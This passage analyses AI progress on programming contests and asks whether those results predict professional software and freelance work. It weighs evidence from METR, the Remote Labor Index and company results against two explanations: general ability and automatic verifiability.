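AI was clearly ahead of most human competitors in programming contests while it still trailed professionals on freelance projects. OpenAI put o3 among the top 200 Codeforces competitors in December 2024, but ten months later the best agent could match a freelancer on only one project in 40. At the end of 2026, AI had beaten the strongest contestants but still did worse than an ordinary professional on most freelance projects.

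AI's contest and software scores improved at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, the month after OpenAI announced o1. It links the wider speed-up in AI to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which also produced the jump in contest ratings. The two improvements therefore seem to have had the same cause. If contest scores were a useful early sign of software scores, they should have jumped some months earlier.

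Contest results correctly suggested that AI would get better at software work, but they were a poor guide to how much it would help. Someone who heard in December 2024 that o3 ranked 175th on Codeforces might have expected AI to save experienced developers a lot of time over the next six months, but METR found that it slowed them down. The same person would have been right to expect agents to handle longer and longer software tasks over the next two years.

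Contest success doesn't seem to predict which company's models will be best at software either. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a result at any of the big finals of 2025 or 2026, yet its models led the late-2026 software tests described above. On the 100 contest problems that DeepReinforce used to test GrandCode, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same. Companies choose which abilities to train and which contests to enter, so a missing contest result may be weak evidence of what a model can do.

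A specialised system can also win contests without being much use for anything else. AlphaCode had a much higher Codeforces rating than GPT-4, but it could only write short programs for contest problems, while GPT-4 could explain an error message, change an existing file or write a database query. Much the same caution applies to GrandCode and NVIDIA's IOI system. A contest result is better evidence of how well AI does software work when it comes from a general model with little special preparation, like those OpenAI entered in 2025.

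### Two explanations

One explanation of this record is that contest wins are early signs of general ability. A hard contest problem requires planning, careful reasoning and checking, and a model that learns these skills can use them elsewhere. On this view, the same models should also get better at tasks that are hard to grade, perhaps after a delay.

In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. He writes that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on verifiable tasks also carry over. He accepts that AI's research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

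The alternative is that AI advances fastest where a computer can check success automatically. A contest's automatic judge can supply the rewards that reinforcement learning needs, but nobody can mark millions of product designs or research plans automatically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and their claim is about where AI improves most. On this view, contest wins should predict success in software only where the work has a similar automatic score.

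The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence for general ability. People judge its projects, most of which have no automatic test, yet the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in little more than a year. If progress depended entirely on automatic checking, this score should have been among the slowest to rise. However, each project comes with a brief and files, so the work is less open-ended than deciding what to build.

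METR's November update supports the other side. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, in a project by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers written by frontier agents. These are single measurements, so they show that AI is weak at such work now, but not that the gap is growing.

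The software figures don't fit either explanation neatly. Opus 5.5 had 86 wins in scientific coding and doubled program speeds, which fits the explanation based on checking, because an agent can measure its own progress on such tasks. But a computer also marks *Multi-step SWE*, where the same model solved fewer than one task in five. Opus 5.5 did best there on optimisation, which also fits that explanation, but both OpenAI models did best on migration.

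OpenAI's internal figures also fit poorly with the idea that AI does best on work that is easy to check. Its agents failed most often at work on serving code, even though testing whether such code works and how fast it runs should be fairly easy. They did well at monitoring training runs, which seems to need more judgement. The size and complexity of a job evidently matter as well as how easily it can be checked. Contest problems are easy to check, but they are also short, self-contained and completely specified, so a contest win can't show which of these properties made the difference.

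METR's study of maintainers comes closest to separating the two explanations, because METR had the same changes graded by both automated tests and maintainers. METR estimated that the share of changes maintainers would merge rose roughly ten percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. This is consistent with a growing gap, but the estimate is based on only four maintainers and on models from 2025 or earlier. Repeating the review with code from Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra would show whether the gap has kept growing.
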